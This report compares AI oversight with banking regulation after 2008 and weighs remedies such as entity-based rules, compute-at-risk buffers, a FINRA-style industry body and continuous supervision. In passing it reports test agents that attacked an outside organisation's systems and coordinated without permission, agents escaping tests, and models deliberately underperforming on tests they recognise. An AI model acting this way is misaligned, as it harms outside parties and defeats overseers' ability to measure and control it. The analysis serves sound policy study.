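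As far as public accounts show, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and didn't approach $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth might apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, and hundreds of agents coordinating without permission could be evidence of increased risk. But a lawyer could argue that the agents never deceived OpenAI. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because New York uses the same definition.

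The public can't check what OpenAI told California because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals starting in January 2027. A broader definition covering any unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems would have clearly included the July attack and Anthropic's three breaches. It would also include many trivial events, such as an agent opening a page without permission, so officials would need a way to sort the reports.

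### Capability from outside the initial training run

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's capability depends largely on the size of its training run. For several years, developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, a long initial run in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. According to Caputo, this was convenient for regulators because larger runs gave better results fairly predictably, so the size of a run roughly indicated what the model could do. The runs also needed huge numbers of scarce chips, so only a few companies could afford them and officials could identify those companies.

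In January 2025 Caputo argued that larger training runs were ceasing to be the main source of AI progress. Developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. One estimate he cites puts the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of which leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Companies were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If progress comes from reasoning and not from pretraining, a rule based on the size of the training run will miss some of the most capable models. Regulators may also find it harder to know which companies to watch, because more of them could reach the frontier.

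The argument is strongest for computation done when a model is used. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, and then lets it spend 50 times as long on each question. The model may solve problems it couldn't before, but the amount of training hasn't changed, so the state laws still don't cover the developer.

The argument is weaker for reasoning that a developer trains into the model. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count this computation toward the total. If the developer in the example uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply. Caputo thought Europe's reference to the "cumulative" computation in training would need quite a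 broad reading to include reasoning models. But a recital of the EU AI Act, a passage that explains how to read the law, counts computation used for fine-tuning and other work that improves a model before deployment. Only the longer reasoning a model does when in use is clearly left out.

Caputo also acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had hit a wall. His prediction that many more companies would reach the frontier is hard to judge from the American industry. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still described the few signers of the White House accord as the leaders of every major American lab. For now, a test based on computing probably identifies most of the companies that matter in the United States, even if it measures their models less well than it used to.

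One reply to Caputo is that lawmakers can update the thresholds. How quickly they can do so differs by jurisdiction:

- The Commission must keep the European criteria in line with technology, and it can bring in a single model by decision.
- California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.
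- New York's new office will include recommended updates in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. It can also write rules to carry out the law and add reporting requirements.

Changing the threshold won't help much if training compute has become the wrong thing to measure. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, it would cover the model in the example and every other model of that size, including many that pose no unusual danger. A company that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and let it reason for even longer would still fall below the threshold.

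The European Commission's power to classify a model by its capabilities avoids this problem in principle. But Caputo expects the Commission to rely mostly on the numerical threshold, because the EU's AI Office has too few staff to evaluate every model. The Commission can act on a dangerous small model only after someone notices the danger.

According to Mondaq, New York's original law also covered models with capabilities similar to a larger model's if the computing cost more than $5 million. This provision would have covered some cheap copies of frontier models, but the amendment removed it. Its drawback was that a developer might not know until after training whether its model was similar enough. In California's review, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict training compute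 much better than capability, which largely explains why lawmakers keep using compute.

A better defense of the thresholds is that they only determine who has to look for danger. A covered large developer's framework must address what its models can do, not just their size. But in California the framework applies only to frontier models. If a developer's smaller model causes a serious incident, the law encourages the company to report it but doesn't require it to. Whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes. An employee responsible for such risks could report a dangerous small model to the Attorney General even though the company has no duty to. Some proposals would close this gap by regulating the developer as a whole instead of its individual models.

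### Open-weight models that others modify

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer must report at release if it trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, because the state laws count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. After release, the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies, and someone who has one may be able to train away its safeguards.

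Someone who downloads a model and modifies it is almost certainly not a frontier developer under the state definitions, which cover only a person who has "used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends another 10^23 making it better at finding security flaws. The modified model may still count as a frontier model, since the definition includes computing from the original run. But the company has used only a thousandth of the threshold, so it has none of a frontier developer's duties.

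Europe has a similar gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. Lawmakers do have a reason not to regulate every modification, since thousands of people make small, harmless changes to open models, and imposing duties on all of them would stop much of this work without making anyone safer.

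How much the gap matters depends on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. If a closed model shows a new and dangerous skill in January, an open one might match it around May. The yearly audit in Illinois and the yearly review of California's definitions are both slower than that. Because training methods improve, an open model's developer could also match a leading model from a few months earlier with less computing, possibly under 10^26 operations. In that case, even the original release would fall outside the state laws.

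The four-month lag is an estimate for general ability, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as hacking. The estimate also doesn't show that people are using modified models to do serious harm. But the lag limits what a rule for leading developers can achieve. Such a rule may keep a dangerous skill from careless people for a few months, which is useful if others spend that time preparing. After that, the closed model's safeguards can't stop someone from using an open model with the same skill.

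### Agents from firms that train no models

Many companies build agents without training a model. A firm might pay to use a developer's model over the internet, connect it to its customers' email and accounting systems, and sell the result as an automated bookkeeper. The firm decides what the agent may open, change and pay for, and those choices can determine how much damage the agent does. Because the firm hasn't trained a model, it isn't a frontier developer in any of the three states, and the accord doesn't apply to it unless it signs.

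The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. Caputo criticizes the Act for regulating "models" when systems and agents may become more important sources of risk. Other parts of the Act cover particular uses, such as running critical infrastructure or deciding school admissions, but the automated bookkeeper would probably fall outside these. Firms whose products are covered also have more time, because the EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

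American states can regulate the firms that use AI as well as those that develop it, and the FRONTIER Act would let them keep doing so. Colorado passed a broad law of this kind in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements. Ordinary law also applies to these firms, and a customer could sue if an AI agent emptied their accounts.

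There is less evidence that this case matters than that internal testing does. In the 2026 incidents described above, developers were running their own models. Their agents also had unusual freedom, because some of the tests were meant to measure how well the agents could attack computers. A bookkeeping agent has a narrower job and usually runs on a model whose developer has already added safeguards.

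The developer may not know what its customers have connected the model to, though, so its safeguards can't account for every use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but leaves the developer to decide how to enforce those restrictions. The developer must also report a critical safety incident involving its model within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident happens inside another firm's product, the developer may not discover it until that firm tells them, and SB 53 doesn't require the firm to do so.

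## How far the banking comparison holds for AI oversight

Several writers draw different lessons for AI oversight from the history of banking. Mehta wants to adapt the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time and missed risks that were building up across the financial system. Mehta sees the same weakness in AI oversight, which concentrates on single models and releases. A trick that gets past the safeguards on one company's agents may also work on similar agents at other companies before any of those companies has finished its own review.

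Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2026) that governments should set up reporting duties before a crisis, because shadow banks did bank-like work almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He also wants the same rules to apply to activities that do the same thing and create the same risks, whatever their legal form. His account overstates how hidden the danger was, since American supervisors knew about the conduits' guarantees and the SEC regulated money market funds. But legal form is a poor test, because a bank that guaranteed a conduit carried nearly the same risk as if it had kept the loans.

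Neither Mehta nor Paech matches particular gaps in AI law to particular parts of the run of 2007 and 2008. Three matches look close, but they are this report's inferences from the two records.

### Where the gaps look alike

Internal deployment resembles the asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) conduit. In both cases, a firm that is already regulated does something risky under lighter rules. Banks needed only a tenth as much capital for loans that they moved to a conduit and promised to support, and a large developer in California doesn't have to publish a report on a frontier model that it uses only internally. If the comparison holds, lawmakers should change how the rules treat internal use, and regulating more companies would do little.

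The comparison could mislead readers about motives. Banks set up conduits largely because the capital rule was lenient, but developers use their models internally because the models are useful, and they would keep doing so under stricter rules. Sponsoring banks also bore most of their conduits' losses, while an agent that escapes from a test harms some other organization. A developer therefore has less reason than a bank to guard against such losses voluntarily.

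People who modify open-weight models, and firms that build agents on someone else's model, look more like money market funds. They offer something similar to what the main rules cover, but those rules apply to different actors. They are also harder to regulate than this comparison suggests. A money market fund was a registered company with a regulator and needed its investors' confidence every day, whereas someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have to register and needs nothing more from the developer.

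Some firms build agents on a model they rent over the internet. The model's developer can cut off a firm whose agent causes trouble, much as a clearing bank could stop lending to a securities dealer. A rule for developers could therefore influence these firms indirectly, which it couldn't do with people who run their own copy of a model.

The White House accord resembles the SEC's program for investment banks, which a firm could leave at any time. If anything, the accord is weaker, because a company that abandons it loses little except goodwill, whereas an investment bank that left the SEC's program would have lost its favorable capital treatment.

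Making the accord compulsory would not be enough. Bear Stearns was still in the SEC's program when it collapsed, and it was passing a test that assumed lenders would always accept good collateral. A compulsory accord could fail in the same way if auditors used a poor test. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the accord, must also obey state laws that carry fines, whereas the investment banks' holding companies had no American supervisor for the whole group other than the SEC.

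### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| How trouble spreads | Lenders leave because they expect others to | Mostly through what models can do and how people use them |
| A promise that prevents it | Deposit insurance | None |
| What supervisors can measure | Assets, debts, capital, cash | Training compute, test results |
| Emergency remedy | Central bank lending | Shutting off hosted models, but not downloaded copies |
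| Hold over the firms | Charters, insurance, central bank credit | Access to customers, chips and data centers |

Bank runs and harms from AI differ most in how they start. In Diamond's example, the same bank survives or fails depending on what its depositors expect. A rumor that an AI model is dangerous doesn't make the model more dangerous, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not anybody expected it.

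Competition among AI developers is the closest parallel to a bank run. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that developers skimp on safety because they expect their rivals to. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying it made little sense to make that promise alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing.

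Even here, depositors and developers have different incentives. A depositor who can wait is better off waiting as long as the others do, so a credible promise is enough to stop the run. But suppose a developer can skip a month of safety tests, and that doing so gains it $100 million in sales if its rival keeps testing and avoids a $100 million loss if the rival skips them too. Skipping is better for the developer in both cases, so changing its decision takes a penalty rather than reassurance about the rival. Anthropic's explanation suggests that some developers would test more if they were sure the others would too, but nobody knows how many.

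Deposit insurance has no equivalent in AI because it prevents bank runs by removing depositors' motive to run. A promise to compensate the victims of an AI accident would leave the accident just as likely, or make it more likely if developers expected someone else to pay. Private insurers probably couldn't cover a catastrophe either. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single airliner.

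Finance also had balance sheets, on which a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so an auditor can check one figure against the others. Mehta concedes that no such equation exists for what a model can do, and that no market continually reprices the risk a developer poses, as the bond market did for Bear Stearns. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on a test, results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty, and a certificate is of little use for a system that keeps changing. Researchers have also shown that some models can deliberately do badly on a test they recognize.

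This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Bear Stearns probably adjusted its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, banks moved conduits off theirs, and nobody recorded most bilateral repo. Financial regulators missed the run even though they had far better measurements than AI regulators have now.

A central bank could also undo much of the damage while it was happening, as the Federal Reserve did in 2008. Mehta points out that no comparable tool exists for a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) once it has spread. Some AI harms are reversible, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall a downloaded model or undo a biological attack, so AI rules have to rely more on prevention.

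Another objection, from Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), is that supervisors have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin is right that no single government benefit matters as much to an AI company as deposit insurance does to a bank. But he overstates how dependent banking was on government, because shadow banking consisted largely of bank-like activity with none of these ties. A frontier developer also can't move abroad as easily as he implies, because it needs huge data centers and scarce chips and would still want American customers.

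### Which cases each remedy would reach

The proposals for better AI oversight differ mainly in whom they cover. The table shows how each one would apply to the cases that current rules cover poorly.

| Remedy | Internal use | Model in training or under test | Small model that reasons longer | Modified open-weight model | Agent from a firm that trains no models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer spends enough | No | No |
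| Sector-wide buffers | Yes | Yes, but the score may be too low | Poorly | No | No |
| Industry body, in Thomas's design | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Partly | Only if it runs an open-weight model |
| Continuous supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes, at supervised firms | No | No |
| Rules for uses | Rarely | No | If the rules cover the use | Yes, for users who obey the law | Yes |

### Regulating the company

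Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They take finance as a precedent because they think AI companies are more like banks than drugmakers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts managing them badly.

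An entity-based rule would close several of the gaps in the state laws. It would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue that trains a powerful model for its own use. It would also cover a small model that reasons for a long time, or hundreds of small models working together, as long as the developer is large enough. Regulators could examine risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen training method. They wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because the company would report at regular intervals and before major decisions.

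Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, though it might seem more direct, would reward developers for not looking for them. If finding a dangerous skill brings a company under the law, the company has a reason to run fewer tests. A trigger based on research spending would not give it that reason, because its research budget stays the same whatever the tests find.

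One objection is that a developer could split itself up, for example by dividing a $2 billion research budget among four subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The reply works against crude evasion, but the history of conduits is less encouraging, because banks got them off their balance sheets openly and regulators allowed it.

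A more serious objection is that danger may spread to models well behind the frontier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimates that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, far below the spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the largest developers would still pose special risks and need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. Entity-based rules would therefore fix the gaps inside large developers but do almost nothing about those outside them.

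### Sector-wide buffers

Mehta would require stronger safeguards as a model's potential for damage grows, just as a bank needs more capital for riskier assets. The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C · A · R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A measures its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system anyone in the industry has. R measures its reach, meaning how many other systems and people it could affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

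Mehta works through an imaginary model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has broad access to tools but can't release software on its own, so its autonomy is about 0.70. Its reach is about 0.15, which is more than its few users would suggest, because its work feeds into software that other systems depend on. The score is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

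The company has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Its reach could be as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

In the example, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the company's secrecy puts the model in that tier. The tier requires 1,000 hours of testing, but the model's 1,680 hours count as only 588 because most of the testers work for the company. The model also scores 0.62 for behaving consistently under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company must restrict the model's network access, stop it from adding to shared software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

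The design rewards openness and gives regulators grounds to act before an accident. It is also the only one of the five proposals that focuses on risks developing at several companies at once. A central office would raise requirements when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry, and watch for attacks that work against several companies' models.

One weakness of the formula, which the example doesn't show, is that it measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader. If another company built a system that scored twice as high as the current leader, the imaginary model's upper value would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its ECAR to about 3.2 × 10^25. The model would then leave the strictest tier on this measure, though it would be no safer. Mehta considers this moving standard appropriate for a system that monitors the whole industry, but a regulator that relied on it could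 relax controls just as the industry became more dangerous.

A rating can also underestimate reach. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a rating made before the test would probably have given them almost no reach. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models. If that minimum were 0.05, a fully autonomous model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and rated at the minimum would score only 1.5 × 10^25, far below the strictest tier.

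Companies would also try to lower their scores, as banks did when regulators let them use their own models to calculate risk. Under international rules, a bank's own calculation now can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Mehta suggests a standard table of scores to play the same role in AI, along with outside audits.

Critics could say that the measures give a false impression of precision because they are estimates built on other estimates. Mehta accepts this danger and replies that a voluntary trial should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable for a trial, but it means the buffers can't yet do what capital requirements do for banks.

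### An industry body under federal supervision

The proposal with the most political support in 2026 copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, a private organization supervised by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerages, which must join it to do business. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who favor a version for AI. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering one.

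What such a body would cover depends on its design. Under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This would repeat the weakness of existing rules, because companies would not submit models they never released.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes broader coverage. Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join the proposed body, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Examiners would also audit how companies train their models. A federal agency would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and companies that deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards. These open-weight rules would work only on businesses that obey the law, so they would not stop a criminal who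 had downloaded a model.

Mandatory membership is the best argument for the body, because it removes the advantage a developer gets from cutting tests while its rivals keep theirs. The body could also change its rules quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

One objection is that the industry would be paying its own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. Defenders reply that independent members can outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. Thomas also proposes collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold it. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board majority is enough. They propose funding the safety standards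 from outside the industry and requiring developers to give testers access to their internal systems.

Thomas argues that outsiders could watch a dozen AI companies far more closely than FINRA can watch thousands of brokerages. Having few firms to watch helps, but the SEC had only five investment banks in its program and still did little about the problems it saw at Bear Stearns.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in August 2026 that the body might not stay fast or private. Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, then gave the SEC much more control over them in 1975 after gaps appeared. The Constitution also makes such a shift more likely, because a private body that can keep a company out of a market needs close government supervision. A federal appeals court has found that FINRA probably can't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC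 reviews the case.

The Cato Institute would instead create several private bodies, each specializing in one risk and answering to a different federal agency, while the government kept the power to punish. Each body would have expertise in its own risk, but companies could exploit the boundaries between them. For example, a model that finds security flaws in laboratory equipment might not clearly belong under either the body for cyber risks or the body for biological ones.

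Ball has proposed a voluntary version, in which developers who accept private oversight get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The SEC offered investment banks a similar bargain. The protection gives developers a reason to join, but the government would have to be willing to take it away.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) supports only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies alongside public oversight. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that they will become a main part of American AI governance anyway, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. If that forecast is right, the government may have less power over these bodies than the SEC has over FINRA.

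### Continuous supervision

The largest banks have supervisors who monitor them all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank groups. These supervisors can demand internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. An AI supervisor could similarly read the records of what a company's agents had done, repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result, and ask managers why they had approved an experiment. Its staff wouldn't need to work at the company's offices, except perhaps when they examined a model's parameters, which the company would not want to leave the building.

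Of all the remedies, this one fits internal deployment and testing best. The break-ins of 2026 happened between releases, when officials would not receive a report under a rule that requires one only at release. A supervisor might not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have asked beforehand how OpenAI was isolating the agents.

The cost looks manageable for a few companies. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six companies would take 120 people. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so salaries would total about $120 million a year. Even if each company spent only $1 billion a year on research, that would be 2 percent of their combined research spending. Hiring enough qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

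Silicon Valley Bank is the best evidence against relying on supervisors, who acted too slowly on the problems they had found there. Tarullo (2026) recalls that the title of a congressional hearing two months after the 2023 bank failures referred to failure. But he also cites Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, who blamed the regulations for failing both the bank and its supervisors. Both explanations could be true, since supervisors find it easier to act when a clear rule supports them.

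Supervisors who work closely with a company may also come to share its views or hope for a job there. Banking agencies limit this by moving staff between banks and making them wait before they take a job at one. After 2008, the agencies began to examine the same issue at several banks together, because they had missed connections between banks when they watched each one separately.

Koonin sees merit in bank-style examination but thinks it would only make American developers more accountable, without controlling what anyone builds abroad. That limit is fair, but American developers caused the break-ins of 2026, so supervision at home would have been worth having.

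### Regulating uses

Some people would leave developers alone and regulate what others do with AI. They argue that developers could then experiment without licenses or technical standards. Koonin thinks rules for uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis are workable, and notes that many already exist. Such rules would cover the firm that trains no models but sells an automated bookkeeper, whether the bookkeeper ran on a rented model or a modified open one.

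They would do little about models that cause harm before anyone outside the developer uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that arose during training, and might even be its victims.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that regulating uses could burden far more people. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. They think even a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, but the bill exempted small businesses from the duties it placed on users.

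Their criticism is convincing against that bill but weaker against narrower rules. A law could require any firm whose agent can move customers' money to limit the amounts, keep a record, and have a way to switch the agent off. Tam, in *United States*, already advises companies to restrict what their AI systems may do and to prepare to disable them. Developers could put similar conditions in their contracts. Such contracts would resemble Geithner's plan to restrain hedge funds through the regulated banks that lent to them and, like that plan, would not reach firms that don't depend on a regulated company.

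### What a wider perimeter would cost

Paech's principle that the same activity should face the same rules is harder to apply to AI than to finance. A regulator can check whether a firm meets the definition of maturity transformation using its balance sheet. The nearest equivalent in AI might be running a highly capable agent with access to someone else's computers. A rule for that activity could cover a developer's tests, a modified open model and an outside firm's agent. But officials would first need a reliable way to measure whether an agent is highly capable, and many ordinary businesses might have to prove that theirs are not.

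Rules for everyone who modifies a model or deploys an agent could cover many thousands of firms, most of them harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, few enough for officials to know each one well. Under the broader rules, officials with the skill to recognize a dangerous system would spend their time on routine filings. Large companies could afford to comply, but small ones might give up.

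Strict rules could also push AI work to where regulators can't see it. Mehta calls this "shadow AI" and would limit it by applying the rules only to frontier projects and the main suppliers of computing power. The risk is plausible, since nonbanks took over some of the lending after American regulators discouraged banks from making certain loans in 2013. The risk is greater for modified open models, which people can run on rented computers, than for the largest training runs, which need data centers that are hard to hide.

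Controlling those models directly would mean restricting who may possess and run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions might become necessary if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they also think the restrictions would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on making power grids, hospitals and other essential services harder to attack. That protection would work no matter who had trained or modified the model.
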